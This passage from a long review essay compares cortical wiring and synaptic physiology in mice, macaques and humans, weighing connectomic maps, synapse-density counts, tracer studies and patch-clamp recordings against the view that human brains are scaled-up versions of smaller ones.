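Loomba, Straehle and colleagues (2022) used such maps to compare species in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, and Helmstaedter's doubts about the scaling view are based on this comparison. The maps covered samples from five mice, one macaque and two people, and contained about 1.6 million synapses in total. The human tissue, from the temporal and frontal cortex, came from brain tumour operations, in which surgeons cut through tissue that the disease has not primarily affected. Loomba and colleagues avoided epilepsy patients because years of medication might have changed their synapses.

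The human samples had a much larger share of interneurons than the mouse samples. In The Transmitter's *Of mice and human interneurons*, Helmstaedter put it at about 30 per cent of neurons in humans and 12 per cent in mice. Other methods give similar human figures. Shapson-Coe and colleagues classified 29 per cent of the neurons in their fragment as interneurons. *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse*, which identified cells in human temporal cortex by their active genes, reports that 11 per cent of all cells were inhibitory neurons and 26 per cent were excitatory. Interneurons were therefore about 30 per cent of neurons.

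Loomba and colleagues found almost the same balance of inhibitory and excitatory synapses on human pyramidal cells as on those of mice. This is unexpected because humans have about three times as many interneurons per excitatory cell, which would be expected to give pyramidal cells far more inhibition. A mouse has 12 interneurons for every 88 excitatory cells, or about 0.14 per excitatory cell, while a human has 30 for every 70, or 0.43.

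The position of synapses is a less reliable guide to the balance of excitation and inhibition in primates than in mice. In mice, excitatory axons mostly end on spines and inhibitory axons mostly end on the shaft of the dendrite, so anatomists can estimate the balance from where the synapses sit. Loomba and colleagues followed the axons and found that those of humans and macaques keep to this pattern less strictly. Pyramidal cells in both species had a larger share of their synapses on shafts than mouse cells did, but some of these extra shaft synapses were excitatory, so estimating from position alone would have overstated inhibition.

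The additional interneurons mostly inhibit other interneurons. The growth was concentrated in bipolar interneurons, a type that prefers to contact other interneurons. According to The Transmitter, they rise from about 20 per cent of interneurons in mice to half in humans. As a share of all neurons, that is an increase from

0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4 per cent to 0.30 × 0.50 = 15 per cent,

or about sixfold. Their preference for other interneurons is also stronger in humans. Combining these changes, Loomba and colleagues estimated that the interneuron-to-interneuron network is about ten times larger in humans. An interneuron that silences another interneuron can release the pyramidal cells that the silenced one was holding back, so a circuit with many such connections might control activity differently even though each pyramidal cell receives the usual balance of inputs.

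The number of inputs per pyramidal cell differed much less, at about 12,000 in mice and 15,000 in humans, although the human cortex is three times as thick. Kanari and colleagues found that human pyramidal cells have about twice as much dendrite as those of mice. Together, these figures imply that a given length of dendrite receives only about 60 per cent as many synapses in humans as in mice (1.25/2). This fits the lower spine density that Loomba and colleagues observed in the human samples, which they did not think was mainly due to the patients' age, but it conflicts with the higher human spine density that Mahon described.

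It is still unclear whether the human interneuron network differs from the mouse's in degree or in kind. Loomba and colleagues called the network "virtually absent in mouse", but mice do have bipolar interneurons, though fewer of them. The team could not tell whether the human network grew from existing types of cell or needed new ones. If existing types are enough, the difference is one of degree. Electrical recordings give some support to this view. *Comparing mouse and human brains* (Wong, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic patterns of inhibitory connection in the two species as strikingly similar.

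Helmstaedter told The Transmitter that most of the network's expansion is already present in macaques. The network therefore cannot explain most of the difference between human and macaque thought. Helmstaedter added that the data pointed to a further increase from macaques to humans, but his group had left this out of the paper. Finding out whether the expansion is a primate trait or an effect of brain size would require mapping a marmoset and a large-brained non-primate.

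The proposed link to thought is a hypothesis. The Max Planck Society announcement cites theoretical work in which networks of mutually inhibiting cells hold a trace of recent events for longer. Helmstaedter considered it "highly plausible" that longer working memory would help with complex tasks, but his group mapped preserved tissue and so did not measure activity or memory. The hypothesis also implies that macaques should have most of the benefit.

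### Fewer synapses per neuron in macaque visual cortex

A year earlier, Gregg Wildenberg of Argonne National Laboratory and his colleagues had compared macaques with mice and found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. In *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* (2021), they reported that macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. This was true of excitatory cells and interneurons, and of excitatory and inhibitory inputs.

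Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne compared neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex, where the cells have similar shapes in macaques and mice. According to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*, they identified nearly 6,000 synapses across 107 macaque neurons and over 9,700 across 81 mouse neurons, or about 56 and 120 per neuron. Cortical neurons have thousands of inputs, so these figures come from samples of each cell's synapses, not full counts.

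An earlier version of the paper, Wildenberg, Rosen and colleagues (2020), *Primate neuronal connections are sparse as compared to mouse*, also found a difference in the balance of inputs. The ratio of excitation to inhibition in macaque neurons was about half that in mice, because excitatory inputs were reduced more than inhibitory ones. Loomba and colleagues, by contrast, found this balance to be nearly constant.

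To explain the sparser connections, Wildenberg's group trained artificial neural networks on cognitive tasks. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their units send signals back to one another. Besides penalising mistakes, the researchers penalised the networks for running costs. In outline, training minimised

errors + a × (cost of synapses) + b × (cost of firing),

where a and b set how expensive each item is. When synapses were expensive, networks with more units ended up with fewer connections per unit. *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* reports that penalising firing did not have this effect. This makes sense, because a network of N units has about N² possible connections, and the cost of filling any fixed fraction of them grows faster than the number of units.

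The model shows that the resources that synapses require could make connections sparse in a large network, but not that this is why they are sparse in macaques. It also predicts that neurons in larger brains generally have fewer synapses. Neither the human data of Loomba and colleagues nor the comparison of primate species below supports this prediction.

Sparse connections may not reduce what a network can do. *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* acknowledges that they make standard artificial networks harder to train and worsen their performance, but concludes that sparse wiring can be efficient in networks built more like cortex. Standard networks differ from cortex in other ways, for example in letting the same unit excite some targets and inhibit others.

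Much of the disagreement between the two comparisons probably comes from the area of cortex studied. Wildenberg's group studied primary visual cortex (V1), while Loomba and colleagues took their primate tissue from temporal, frontal and parietal areas. V1 is unusual in primates. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched and more spiny than those in primates* reports that V1 pyramidal cells are larger and spinier in rodents with larger brains, but much the same across primates. In the prefrontal cortex of primates, pyramidal cells do grow with the size of the area. Neurons with few inputs are therefore likely in a macaque's V1, and the result need not apply to the rest of its cortex.

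### Is synapse density constant?

Wildenberg's group had no human tissue, and a human neuron may have more synapses than a macaque's. *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution* (Sherwood, Miller and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of synapses per neuron across 25 primate species, including humans. The researchers stained a protein found in the endings of axons and counted the stained spots in primary visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects. They also counted neurons in neighbouring slices.

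The density of synapses hardly depended on brain size. It averaged 256 million per cubic millimetre, and the highest value was only 1.9 times the lowest. The density of neurons fell as brains grew, so the number of synapses per neuron rose. In the upper layers of inferior temporal cortex, neuron density fell roughly as

(brain mass)^−0.155,

which means that a primate with ten times the brain mass would have about 1.4 times as many synapses per neuron. Humans had the most synapses per neuron of any species, but generally about as many as a primate with a brain that size should have. Most species contributed a single animal, so the trend is more reliable than the value for any one species.

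By this rule, a macaque should have fewer synapses per neuron than a human. If a macaque's brain is about twenty times lighter and human pyramidal cells have 15,000 inputs, macaque pyramidal cells should have about 9,400, roughly a fifth fewer than a mouse's 12,000. So the difference between macaques and humans accounts for part of the conflict, but not for a twofold to fivefold gap. The choice of layer accounts for even less, since Sherwood and colleagues found only about 14 million more synapses per cubic millimetre in the upper layers than in the lower ones, or 5 per cent of the average.

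Neuroscientists have often assumed that synapse density is about the same in all mammals. The results of Sherwood and colleagues support this within primates, but estimates from different laboratories are hard to compare. Two teams have reconstructed synapses in many small blocks of human brain tissue taken after death. Montero-Crespo, Dominguez-Alvaro and colleagues (2020) examined part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in five people (*Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field*). Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025) examined the entorhinal cortex, which links the hippocampus to the neocortex, in three people (*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*). The table gives densities in synapses per cubic micrometre; one per cubic micrometre equals a billion per cubic millimetre.

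| Human tissue | Source | Synapses per cubic micrometre |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus (CA1) | Montero-Crespo and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Entorhinal cortex | Plaza-Alonso and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Inferior temporal cortex, upper layers | Sherwood and colleagues | 0.36 |
| Temporal cortex, with some white matter | Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 0.15 |

Some of these differences are real, since density ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 between layers even within the hippocampal samples. But the last two rows differ more than twofold although both come from temporal cortex, and DeFelipe's figure of a billion synapses per cubic millimetre is higher than any of them. The methods also give different proportions of excitatory synapses. Montero-Crespo and Plaza-Alonso each found about 94 per cent, whereas Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated 67 per cent. When methods vary this much, a comparison between species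 is informative only if one laboratory measured both in the same way.

The two electron-microscope comparisons meet that condition, and both suggest that mice have a higher synapse density than primates. For mouse and human temporal cortex, one can multiply the neuron densities from Kanari and colleagues by the inputs per pyramidal cell from Loomba and colleagues:

mouse: 137,600 neurons × 12,000 ≈ 1.65 billion synapses per cubic millimetre

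human: 25,700 neurons × 15,000 ≈ 0.39 billion synapses per cubic millimetre.

The mouse density is about four times as high. This estimate is rough because it assumes interneurons have as many inputs as pyramidal cells and combines data from different laboratories. But the difference is similar for macaque visual cortex. Wildenberg and colleagues found about the same density of neurons there as in mice, so with two to five times fewer synapses per neuron, the density of synapses must also be two to five times lower.

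The two comparisons look much more alike when synapses are counted by volume, because in both the primate has a few times fewer per cubic millimetre. Human temporal cortex also has about a fifth as many neurons in the same volume, so each neuron still receives plenty of inputs. Neurons in macaque visual cortex are packed as closely as in the mouse, so each receives fewer.

Constant synapse density is therefore a reasonable rule for primates, but probably not for mammals in general. This weakens Herculano-Houzel's comparison of the cow and the chimpanzee, which assumed equal density. Someone would have to measure the density in cows before ruling out synapses as an explanation for the difference in behaviour.

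### Where the extra human synapses come from

A human cortex has far more synapses than a mouse cortex, and it is possible to work out how much of the difference comes from having more neurons. The total is the number of neurons times the average number of synapses per neuron. With about 1,000 times as many neurons and 15,000 inputs per cell instead of 12,000, the ratio of the totals is

1,000 × 1.25 = 1,250.

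Because the factors multiply, the fair way to measure each one's share of the gap is by its logarithm. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1.25 is about 0.1, so the number of neurons accounts for about 97 per cent of the gap.

The factor of 1.25 is the less certain of the two. It comes from pyramidal cells in a few small samples, and other human data give quite different averages. The fragment that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped had about 9,500 synapses per neuron, fewer than in the mouse, while DeFelipe's figures imply 37,000. Even at 37,000 synapses per neuron, the difference in neuron number would account for 86 per cent of the gap.

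This is good evidence for the scaling view, but only for totals. The calculation counts all synapses equally, so a change in a small part of the circuit barely affects it. The interneuron network grew tenfold while inputs per pyramidal cell grew by a quarter. If connections between interneurons strongly affect what the cortex can do, the total will not reflect that.

### Strong connections in the human fragment

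The map by Shapson-Coe and colleagues covers all six layers of the cortex and includes about 57,000 cells, about 16,000 of them neurons. It has no matching map from another species, so on its own it cannot show that any feature in it is unique to humans. It does show in detail how human neurons distribute their connections.

Most connections are weak. When an axon connected to another cell, it made just one synapse 96.5 per cent of the time and made four or more synapses less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But 39 per cent of the 2,743 neurons with at least 3,000 synapses in the sample received seven or more synapses from at least one axon. One pyramidal cell made 53 synapses on a nearby interneuron.

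A few strong connections would arise by chance among so many axons. To test whether chance could explain the ones they found, the researchers simulated axons that kept their real paths and number of synapses but connected at random to dendrites within reach. Strong connections were much rarer in the simulation than in the tissue, so the neurons seem to favour certain partners. The result is also a reason for caution about networks computed from the shapes of cells, such as those Kanari and colleagues built by finding places where an axon passes within 2 micrometres of a dendrite. An axon's path helps to determine which cells it can contact, but not how strongly it will connect to them.

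Earlier studies had found occasional strong connections in rodents, so they are not unique to humans. Finding out whether they are more common or stronger in humans will require comparing species with the same method. The fragment also contained 876 "triangular" cells, most of them in the deep layers, each with one unusually large dendrite near its base. In most of these cells, the large dendrite pointed in one of two opposite directions, a pattern nobody had described before. Nobody knows what the pattern does or which other species, if any, have it.

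All these maps are limited because they come from only a few people. Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of their patient's epilepsy or its treatment, and some features of the tissue, such as axons curled into whorls, might be signs of disease or just rare. Wiring may also differ a great deal among healthy people. In one tiny worm, about 40 per cent of the connections between neurons vary between genetically identical animals, and human cortex depends much more on experience than the worm's nervous system does.

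Plaza-Alonso and colleagues therefore prefer many small samples from several people to one large sample from one person. The human entorhinal cortex alone has a volume of about 730 to 1,100 cubic millimetres. At 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, imaging all of it in one person would produce 1,000 to 1,500 petabytes. Small samples can show how much the density and type of synapses vary between people, but they are too small for tracing a circuit from cell to cell. Loomba and colleagues needed larger volumes to find the interneuron network, and they had tissue from only two people.

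### Connections between areas

Anatomists cannot yet use electron microscopy to follow axons across a large brain, so they study how distant areas connect by injecting a tracer dye into one area. Axons that end there take up the dye and carry it back to their cell bodies. The anatomists then count the dyed cells in every other area to find which areas send signals to the injected one and how many neurons each contributes.

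*The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) compares results obtained by nearly the same procedure in the three species. In the mouse, 97 per cent of the possible connections between cortical areas exist, compared with 62 per cent in both the marmoset and the macaque. The mouse's primary visual cortex exchanges signals with every area tested, including those for hearing and movement, while a primate's connects to only about 45 per cent of areas, most of them visual. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* notes that each neuron in the visual cortex also sends its axon to more areas in the mouse than in primates.

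A simple rule describes much of this. The chance that an axon reaches a given distance d falls roughly as

e^(−λd),

where λ determines how steeply it falls. Finlay (2016), in *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex*, explains what this means for brains of different sizes. Axons from one spot reach up to about 10 millimetres in the mouse and 50 in the macaque, but the macaque's cortex has about 200 times the surface area. Ten millimetres is enough to cross the mouse's cortex, whereas 50 millimetres covers only about half the extent of the macaque's. Over the first 1.5 millimetres or so, the chance of a connection falls at the same rate in both species.

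The rule also predicts how often connections run in both directions and how often groups of areas are all connected to one another. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* reports that connection strengths between areas have the same kind of distribution in all three species, with a few very strong connections and many weak ones. A change in size under shared rules can therefore turn a cortex where nearly all areas connect directly into one with more specialised groups of areas. This fits the scaling view, although the resulting circuit is not just a larger copy of the smaller one.

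The tracer results also cast doubt on Herculano-Houzel's comparison of the cortex to a small-world network. Magrou and colleagues argue that the label is not useful for a network in which 62 per cent of possible connections exist, because any two areas would be only a few connections apart even if the connections were random. They expect the networks of still larger brains to be more like a lattice, where areas connect mainly to their neighbours.

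It is unclear how much of the difference between mice and monkeys comes from brain size. A marmoset's brain is far smaller than a macaque's, yet both have 62 per cent of the possible connections between cortical areas. This figure, lower than the mouse's, could be a primate trait. The match between the two monkeys could also result from how researchers drew the boundaries between areas. They divided the marmoset's cortex into 117 areas and the macaque's into 91, and Magrou and colleagues think an equally fine map of the macaque would look somewhat sparser. As a better test, they suggest studying the mouse lemur, a primate with a brain of only 1.8 grams, about the size of a rat's, and the capybara, a rodent with a brain nearly as heavy as some macaques'. If the difference comes from size, the lemur should have dense connections like a mouse and the capybara sparser ones like a macaque.

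Researchers cannot inject tracers into living people, so they map human connections with a form of magnetic resonance imaging that follows water moving along bundles of axons. This method often reports connections that do not exist. In macaques, where both methods are possible, Magrou and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.59 between imaging and tracer results, which falls by half when the strongest quarter of the connections is excluded.

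The human value of λ is therefore uncertain. Extrapolating from smaller brains gives 0.1 per millimetre, while an imaging study found 0.04. Magrou and colleagues interpret the lower value as a steeper decline with distance, but in the formula a smaller λ makes the decline gentler. At 0.04, the chance of a connection would halve about every 17 millimetres, instead of about every 7 at 0.1. If a more reliable method confirmed the lower value, humans would have more long-range connections than their brain size predicts.

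Imaging works on almost any brain, including those of dead animals. Scientific American's *How Human Brains Are Different* describes a survey by Yaniv Assaf of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues, who scanned the brains of 123 mammal species, from tiny bats to humans. They found that in every species, it takes roughly the same number of steps to get from one place in the brain's network to another. Species with fewer connections between the two halves of the brain had more short connections within each half.

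The tracer results are compatible with this. If any two areas without a direct connection can reach each other through one other area, the average path in the mouse has

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.03 steps,

and the average path in the macaque has 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 = 1.38 steps. Paths in the macaque are longer, but only by about a third, in a cortex with 200 times the area. Similar path lengths therefore leave room for considerable differences in which areas connect directly.

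Humans and chimpanzees differ in some of those details. Martijn van den Heuvel, James Rilling and their colleagues compared the two species using brain imaging and found 33 connections only in humans and 255 in both. The human-only connections were longer on average and linked areas involved in language, tool use and imitation. The link between Broca's and Wernicke's areas was also stronger in humans. These findings are among the better evidence that human brains differ from those of our closest relatives, and they concern connections between areas, not cells or local circuits. But imaging can miss where an axon ends or turns, and the human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's, so some of the 33 connections could reflect the limits of the method or the effects of size.

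## What recordings from living human tissue show

Measuring a synapse's strength requires living cells. Human cells for this work come from epilepsy and tumour operations, like the tissue in the wiring maps, but the tissue has to reach a laboratory while its neurons are still alive. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for using it: the patient has to consent, the operation has to require removing the tissue anyway, doctors must not need it for diagnosis, and handling it must not noticeably prolong the surgery.

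### How the tissue is kept alive and recorded

Peng and Mittermaier (2026) describe the usual procedure in *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*. Staff carry the tissue to the laboratory in ice-cold artificial cerebrospinal fluid, an oxygenated salt solution, and cut it into slices about 0.4 millimetres thick. The slices run from the surface of the cortex to the white matter, so they include all the cortical layers. At room temperature, the neurons and their synapses keep working for more than 24 hours. Medical Xpress' *Study finds that human neuron signals flow in one direction* (2024) gives a limit of two days.

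To record from a neuron, a researcher presses the tip of a fine glass pipette against it until the membrane seals to the glass, then breaks the membrane inside the tip. The pipette can now measure the cell's voltage or inject current. In a paired recording, the researcher does this to two neurons, makes one fire, and looks for a response in the other about a millisecond later. The researcher repeats this many times, then swaps the neurons' roles. The recording shows whether the neurons are connected in either direction, how long the signal takes, how large the response is, how often there is no response, and how the response changes when the first cell fires several times in quick succession.

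More pipettes allow many more tests, because n neurons have n × (n − 1) possible connections. A pair has 2, eight neurons have 56 and ten have 90. But if each attempt to patch a cell succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all ten attempts succeed only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). Peng and Mittermaier's laboratory at the Charité hospital in Berlin therefore built a device that washes a failed pipette in detergent and tries again. In one human slice, they recorded from 17 neurons over three sessions and found 38 connections among the 150 they tested. With two devices side by side, they can test up to 700 connections in tissue from one person.

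### Release sites at synapses onto interneurons

A single action potential in a human pyramidal cell can make a nearby interneuron fire, which is not typical of other species. Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) looked for the reason in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*. They recorded 39 connections in tissue from 26 tumour patients and 26 connections in rats. Each ran from a pyramidal cell in layer 2 or 3 to a fast-spiking interneuron, a common type that inhibits its neighbours quickly. The average current in the receiving cell was 259 picoamperes in humans and 76 in rats, though it rose and decayed equally fast in both.

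A larger current could come from more contacts between the two cells, from a bigger response to each packet of transmitter, or from more packets. Molnár and colleagues separated these possibilities as follows:

1. In 10 human and 12 rat connections, they changed the amount of calcium in the bath, which changes the probability that a release site lets go of its packet. At each calcium level they measured the average response and how much it varied.
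2. They used these measurements to estimate the number of release sites in each connection and the response to a single packet.
3. They filled cells with a marker and counted, under a light microscope, the places where the axon seemed to touch the other cell's dendrites. The people counting did not know the estimates from the recordings.
4. With an electron microscope, they examined the active zone, the patch of the axon's membrane where release happens. They measured its area and counted the vesicles, tiny sacs of transmitter, that were docked there.

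The second step relies on a simple model. Suppose a connection has N release sites, each releases a packet with probability p, and each packet produces a response q. Then

average response = Npq

variance = Np(1 − p)q² = q × average − average²/N.

Changing the calcium concentration changes p but not N or q, so the points lie on a parabola. Its initial slope gives q, and its curvature gives N.

| Average value | Human | Rat |
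|---|---|---|
| Contacts per connection | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Release sites per connection | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| Release sites per contact | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Area of active zone (square micrometres) | 0.077 | 0.041 |
| Docked vesicles per active zone | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Release probability | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Action potentials with no response | 2% | 39% |

The last two rows are both for 1.5 millimolar calcium. Neither the response to a single packet nor the number of contacts differed significantly between the species, so most of the extra current came from additional release sites. The figures of 6.2 and 1.6 are indirect, since each is one group average divided by another. Molnár and colleagues had both measurements for only four human pairs, which averaged 5.7 sites per contact, and one rat pair, which had 2.6. The count of docked vesicles shows a similar ratio and is better evidence, because it doesn't depend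 on the model.

If every site has a release probability of 0.2 and acts independently, a connection with 5 sites fails completely 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5), and one with 20 sites fails 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). Going from 5 to 20 sites also raises the average number of packets released from one to four and makes the response steadier, as its standard deviation falls from 89 to 45 per cent of the average. A human pyramidal cell therefore reaches its interneuron nearly every time it fires, whereas a rat's often fails to.

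This is a difference of degree, since large active zones in rats also release several packets at once. But human synapses are not simply enlarged rat synapses. Human active zones had about twice the area of the rat's but four times as many release sites. A rat synapse enlarged to the human area at the same density would have about three sites, compared with six in the human synapse. Molnár and colleagues acknowledged that the larger number might simply result from larger neurons and synapses, which a comparison of two species cannot rule out.

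Evidence is mixed on whether synapses between pyramidal cells are stronger in humans. Eichler and colleagues cite one study that found human responses about three times as large as those in mice, with almost no failures, but also a review that found the responses relatively similar across species. Mahon counts the synaptic properties of pyramidal cells among the features that mammals share. The difference in recovery speed is clearer. After a burst of 30 signals per second, human connections regained their full strength within half a second. Tore and colleagues write that researchers have not observed this in rodents.

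### Longer dendrites in layer 5

A neuron that spans a thicker cortex needs longer dendrites, and signals weaken as they travel along them. Ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, affect how much the signals weaken and whether the dendrite can amplify them. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded directly from the dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells, with pipettes placed up to 1.8 millimetres from the cell body. They made 42 such recordings in tissue from seven patients and 88 in tissue from 22 rats.

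In both rats and humans, a steady voltage fell by half over about 450 micrometres on its way along a dendrite to the cell body, but the human dendrites were much longer. One recording near the far end of a rat dendrite was 531 micrometres from the cell body, and one near the far end of a human dendrite was 1,374 micrometres away. If the voltage kept halving at the same rate, 44 per cent of it would reach the cell body in the rat and 12 per cent in the human.

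Dendrites can also produce electrical spikes. In rats, these travel to the cell body and help it fire a rapid burst of action potentials. In the human cells, the spikes were smaller and briefer and could die out on the way. Few of the human cells fired bursts, whereas most of the rat cells did.

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested whether the difference between human and rat cells was due to the distance or to different channels. They held the voltage at a rat's cell body fixed, which cut the dendrite off from it electrically, and the rat's dendritic spikes shrank to human proportions. When they held the dendrite's voltage fixed instead, the cell body stopped firing bursts. In a computer model of the rat cell, lengthening the main dendrite reproduced the human behaviour if the total number of channels stayed the same, but not if channels were added to keep their density constant. If the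 model was right, human dendrites should have fewer channels per unit of membrane, so the researchers pulled off small patches of dendrite and measured the current through one type, the HCN channel. The current was 4.6 picoamperes in human patches and 13.1 in rat patches, although the human patches came from only two patients.

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues concluded that a human layer 5 neuron is approximately a stretched rat neuron. A stretched neuron may still work differently, so this finding supports the scaling view less than it seems to. If the far dendrites are nearly cut off from the cell body, they might process their inputs separately, which would let a single neuron compute more. The isolation might instead be a drawback that the living brain corrects in ways a slice doesn't reveal. The researchers left this question open.

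### Ten species and one exception

Three years later, the same group measured layer 5 neurons in ten species: Etruscan shrews, gerbils, mice, rats, guinea pigs, ferrets, rabbits, marmosets, macaques and humans (Trafton, *Scientists have found a key difference between human and animal brains*). The comparison changed the interpretation of the earlier result. The group studied HCN channels and two kinds of potassium channel, and found that larger neurons had more channels per unit of membrane in the nine non-human species.

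*Beyond scaling*, a 2026 article on how brains reorganise, explains the pattern by geometry. A thick branch has less membrane for its volume than a thin one. For a cylinder of diameter d,

membrane area / volume = 4/d,

so doubling the diameter halves the membrane in a given volume. If the density of channels in the membrane doubles as well, the number of channels per cubic millimetre stays the same. The nine species followed this rule closely enough that a cubic millimetre of shrew cortex and one of rabbit cortex could carry about the same total current. Humans did not. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of mouse models of epilepsy, puts the human value at about a quarter of the predicted one.

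This is stronger evidence than a difference between rats and humans alone, because a line can be fitted to any two points. Data from nine species spanning a huge range of sizes make it possible to predict what a human neuron would be like if only size mattered. Human neurons are larger than a rat's, so they should have had a higher density of channels, but their density was lower. The two monkey species followed the rule, so being a primate does not explain the exception either.

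The prediction still extends the rule beyond the animals used to establish it. Humans had the largest brains in the sample, and the group did not measure apes, elephants or whales. The rule might not hold in the same form for any very large brain, or the departure from it might have arisen in an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. Mark Harnett, who led the study at MIT, suggested that having fewer channels saves energy, which the human brain can use for more complicated synapses or more frequent firing. Nobody has traced where the energy goes. Some of it may go to action potentials. Tore and colleagues expect these to use more energy in human pyramidal cells than in mouse ones, because the sodium and potassium currents overlap more.

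The exception also applies to layer 5, but Peng and Mittermaier report that human pyramidal cells in the upper layers have a higher density of HCN channels than rodent cells do. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* contrasts upper-layer neurons, whose properties help distant signals reach the cell body, with layer 5 neurons, whose distant dendrites are more isolated. The claim that human neurons have fewer ion channels is therefore too broad.

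Even recordings from layer 5 alone may not compare equivalent cells. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports that neurons that send their axons out of the cortex to deeper parts of the brain make up 20 to 30 per cent of layer 5 excitatory neurons in mice but only 2 to 6 per cent in humans. A researcher who records from layer 5 cells without sorting them by type will therefore sample more of these neurons in mice than in humans, which could account for some of the apparent difference between the species.

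### One-way connections among human pyramidal cells

In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005) made several hundred recordings in rat visual cortex, each from four layer 5 cells at once. They found more two-way connections, in which two pyramidal cells each connect to the other, than chance would produce. Peng and Mittermaier cite other rodent studies in which such connections were up to four times as common as expected. Strong loops between similar cells could amplify a signal.

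Peng, Bjelde and colleagues (2024), in *Directed and acyclic synaptic connectivity in the human layer 2-3 cortical microcircuit*, found no such excess in human temporal cortex. About 15.8 per cent of the possible connections between pyramidal cells existed. If connections form independently, the expected share of pairs connected in both directions is

0.158² ≈ 2.5 per cent,

or 25 pairs in every 1,000. The human data matched this. At the same connection rate, a fourfold excess would give 100 pairs. It would also change what a typical connection looks like. By chance alone, only about 9 per cent of connected pairs are connected in both directions, whereas with the fourfold excess nearly half would be. The two-way connections in the human tissue were no stronger than the one-way ones, either.

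The team also searched groups of up to six neurons for loops, in which a signal passes from cell to cell and returns to where it started. Loops were rarer than in random networks with the same overall rate of connection, and even densely connected groups could be drawn with every connection pointing the same way. Loops were rarer partly because neurons tended to connect to cells deeper in the cortex than themselves. Including this tendency in the random networks removed more than half of the excess of one-way patterns, but not all.

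Medical Xpress reports that the team studied several hundred connections in each tissue sample. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons* (Planert, Mittermaier and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from the same laboratory, covered 23 epilepsy patients and found 1,419 connections among 9,834 possible ones. The earlier recordings from human cortex described here are all much smaller, so the human pattern itself is well supported.

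To test whether the pattern might be useful, Peng and colleagues built artificial networks of excitatory and inhibitory units with connection rates like those of the tissue, and trained them to recognise spoken digits. A network with the additional two-way connections of rodent cortex would have needed about 400 units to do as well as a network of 200 randomly connected units, while a human-like network without loops would have needed about 150. The rodent-like network would therefore have needed about 2.7 times as many units as the human-like one.

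That is a large gain from wiring alone, but it is small compared with the thousandfold difference in the number of neurons between mice and people. The factor also cannot be applied to brains, because the model's units were much simpler than neurons and all alike within each group, and digit recognition is one short task. A task that required holding on to information might favour loops.

The evidence for a difference between humans and rodents is weaker than the evidence for the human finding. Song and colleagues studied layer 5 of rodent visual cortex, while Peng and colleagues studied layers 2 and 3 of human temporal cortex. Peng and Mittermaier acknowledge that region, age, the distance between the cells and the number recorded at once could all contribute to the difference. Recordings made in the same way from layers 2 and 3 of rodent temporal cortex would show how much of the difference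 remains.

### Synapses onto interneurons that follow the same rules

Wong and colleagues point out that researchers who look for differences will eventually find some. A laboratory that tests 20 independent properties at the usual 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one difference when none exists. Most of the differences above are too large to have arisen by chance, but if researchers report differences more readily than similarities, the literature will still be biased towards differences.

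One of the best tests of similarity is how synapses respond when a pyramidal cell fires several times in a row. In rodents, the response depends on which cell receives the signal. Synapses onto interneurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, a group that includes most fast-spiking interneurons, start strong and weaken with each signal, while those onto interneurons that contain somatostatin start weak and strengthen. As a result, the parvalbumin interneurons provide inhibition immediately, and the somatostatin interneurons provide it only if the firing continues.

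Kim, Radaelli and colleagues (2023), in *Target cell-specific synaptic dynamics of excitatory to inhibitory neuron connections*, looked for the same rule in tissue from 31 people. They recorded from up to eight neurons at a time in layers 2 and 3 and found 89 connected pairs. They used some slices fresh and kept others alive for up to nine days, long enough for a harmless virus to make the interneurons glow so that they were easier to find. After recording, they identified each interneuron's type by staining for the products of its genes or with a classifier trained on the electrical behaviour of known cells.

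The human synapses changed in the same way as rodent synapses. Those onto parvalbumin cells typically weakened, while those onto other interneurons, including somatostatin cells, grew stronger. The genetic basis also seems to be shared. In rodents, a gene called *Elfn1* makes synapses onto somatostatin cells start weak, and in both mice and humans it is active in somatostatin cells but not in parvalbumin cells. Kim and colleagues found 147 genes, many of them involved in synapses, that distinguished the two types of interneuron in the same way in both species.

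Identifying the cells was the weak point. Stains for parvalbumin were often faint, and Wong and colleagues report that the classifier was about 76 per cent accurate. But misidentified cells would make the two types look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

These results are compatible with those of Molnár and colleagues, who studied much the same connection from pyramidal cells to fast-spiking interneurons. The connection has a different number of release sites in humans and rats, but it changes with use according to the same rule in both. For this part of the circuit, then, changing quantities would be enough to turn one species' version into the other's.

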